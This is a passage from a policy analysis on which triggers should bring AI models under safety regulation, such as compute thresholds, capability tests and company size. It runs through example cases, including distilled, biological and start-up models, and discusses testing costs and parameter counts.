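The best trigger depends partly on what a law is for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) traces California's system, in which companies disclose evidence about risks and the government checks it, to the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Large developers have most of that evidence, so a law meant to gather it can reasonably focus on them. A law meant to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon has to cover any developer that could make such a model. Governments want to do both, and they face what *Trust but Verify* calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early risks locking in bad rules while waiting leaves society exposed.

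Bommasani suggests that a threshold using compute and test results together might improve on either. One such rule could have three steps, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

1. A developer that plans to use more than 10^24 operations, including post-training and synthetic data, notifies the regulator and protects the weights.
2. Independent testers measure the finished model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that does too well needs safeguards against that particular danger.
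3. If the developer has more than $500 million in revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, it also needs a company-wide safety framework and outside audits.

The compute threshold makes testing compulsory, so a developer can't escape the rule by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities. Company size affects only the third step. If size were a condition for the whole rule, a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt.

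The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. The large model's developer spends $3 billion a year on research, and the other three developers are small.

| Model | Compute | Combined rule | 10^26 threshold alone | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 5 × 10^25 | Test, plus company-wide duties | Missed | Covered |
| Distilled small model | 6 × 10^23, or 2.6 × 10^24 with the teacher's outputs | Test only if the outputs count | Missed | Missed |
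| Specialised biological model | 2 × 10^24 | Test, but a suitable one may not exist | Missed | Missed |
| Start-up's general model | 3 × 10^24 | Test, but no company-wide duties | Missed | Missed |

**The large general model** is the easiest case. It is below California's threshold, as Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models are, but fifty times over the threshold in the combined rule. The developer would know long before training that it had to secure the weights and prepare for testing.

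**The distilled model** is above the threshold only if the law counts the computation used to generate the teacher's answers. If the developer used a public collection of those answers, the European exemption for public data would probably keep the model below the threshold. The rule could close part of this gap by requiring a test for any student whose teacher did too well in step 2. This would cover some harmless phone models, but they would only have to pass a test. The requirement wouldn't help when nobody knows which model was the teacher, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests of individual models.

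**The biological model** is about the size of Evo 2. The compute threshold covers it but would miss AlphaFold 2, which is far smaller. A lower threshold for biology creates other problems. Hooker notes that a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 2023 order's biological threshold sixfold without clearly being riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and a threshold lowered to match would cover a great many laboratories. The training data and the intended task would be better triggers for these models, though testing the models may still require laboratory work.

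**The start-up's model** would have cost about $3 million to train at Clark's 2024 prices. If testing showed that it was very good at breaking into networks, the start-up would need safeguards against that, but not a company-wide framework. A $300,000 test would add 10% to the cost of this model but only about 0.6% to the cost of the large one, so the state might have to pay for small developers' tests, or start with a cheap test and use the full one only for models that score highly on it.

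The combined rule covers more cases than either simple rule, but it needs many more tests. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 53 models will have been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. Each tenfold band in their data contains roughly as many models as the next, so a threshold of 10^24 would probably add at least 50 more, plus obscure, unrecorded models. Skilled testers are scarce, and the Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A regulator with few testers might have to start at 10^25 and accept that it would miss the start-up.

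### Where parameter count or effective dimension could help

Parameter count adds little to the first step once the regulator knows the training compute, but it is more useful when the developer won't disclose that. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put OpenAI's o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the figure may be wrong. If it is right, pre-training would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, by the formula C = 6ND. That is almost four times the 45 trillion DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, so o1-mini was very probably below the threshold. A regulator could use the same calculation to decide whose reported figures to check.

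In the second step, total parameter count could suggest which tests to run first, because larger models recall more obscure facts, though testing recall directly would be better. The count is more helpful in choosing safeguards for a dangerous model with public weights, since it determines what equipment people need to run it. At four bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, while a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 800 gigabytes. If both had the same dangerous ability, the smaller one would be harder to contain, yet a parameter threshold puts stricter rules on larger models.

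Effective dimension can't help in the first step, because nobody can measure it before training. In the second step, the intrinsic dimension of a dangerous task could help estimate how easily an attacker could fine-tune the model for that task, but only after testers had found out whether the model could be made dangerous.
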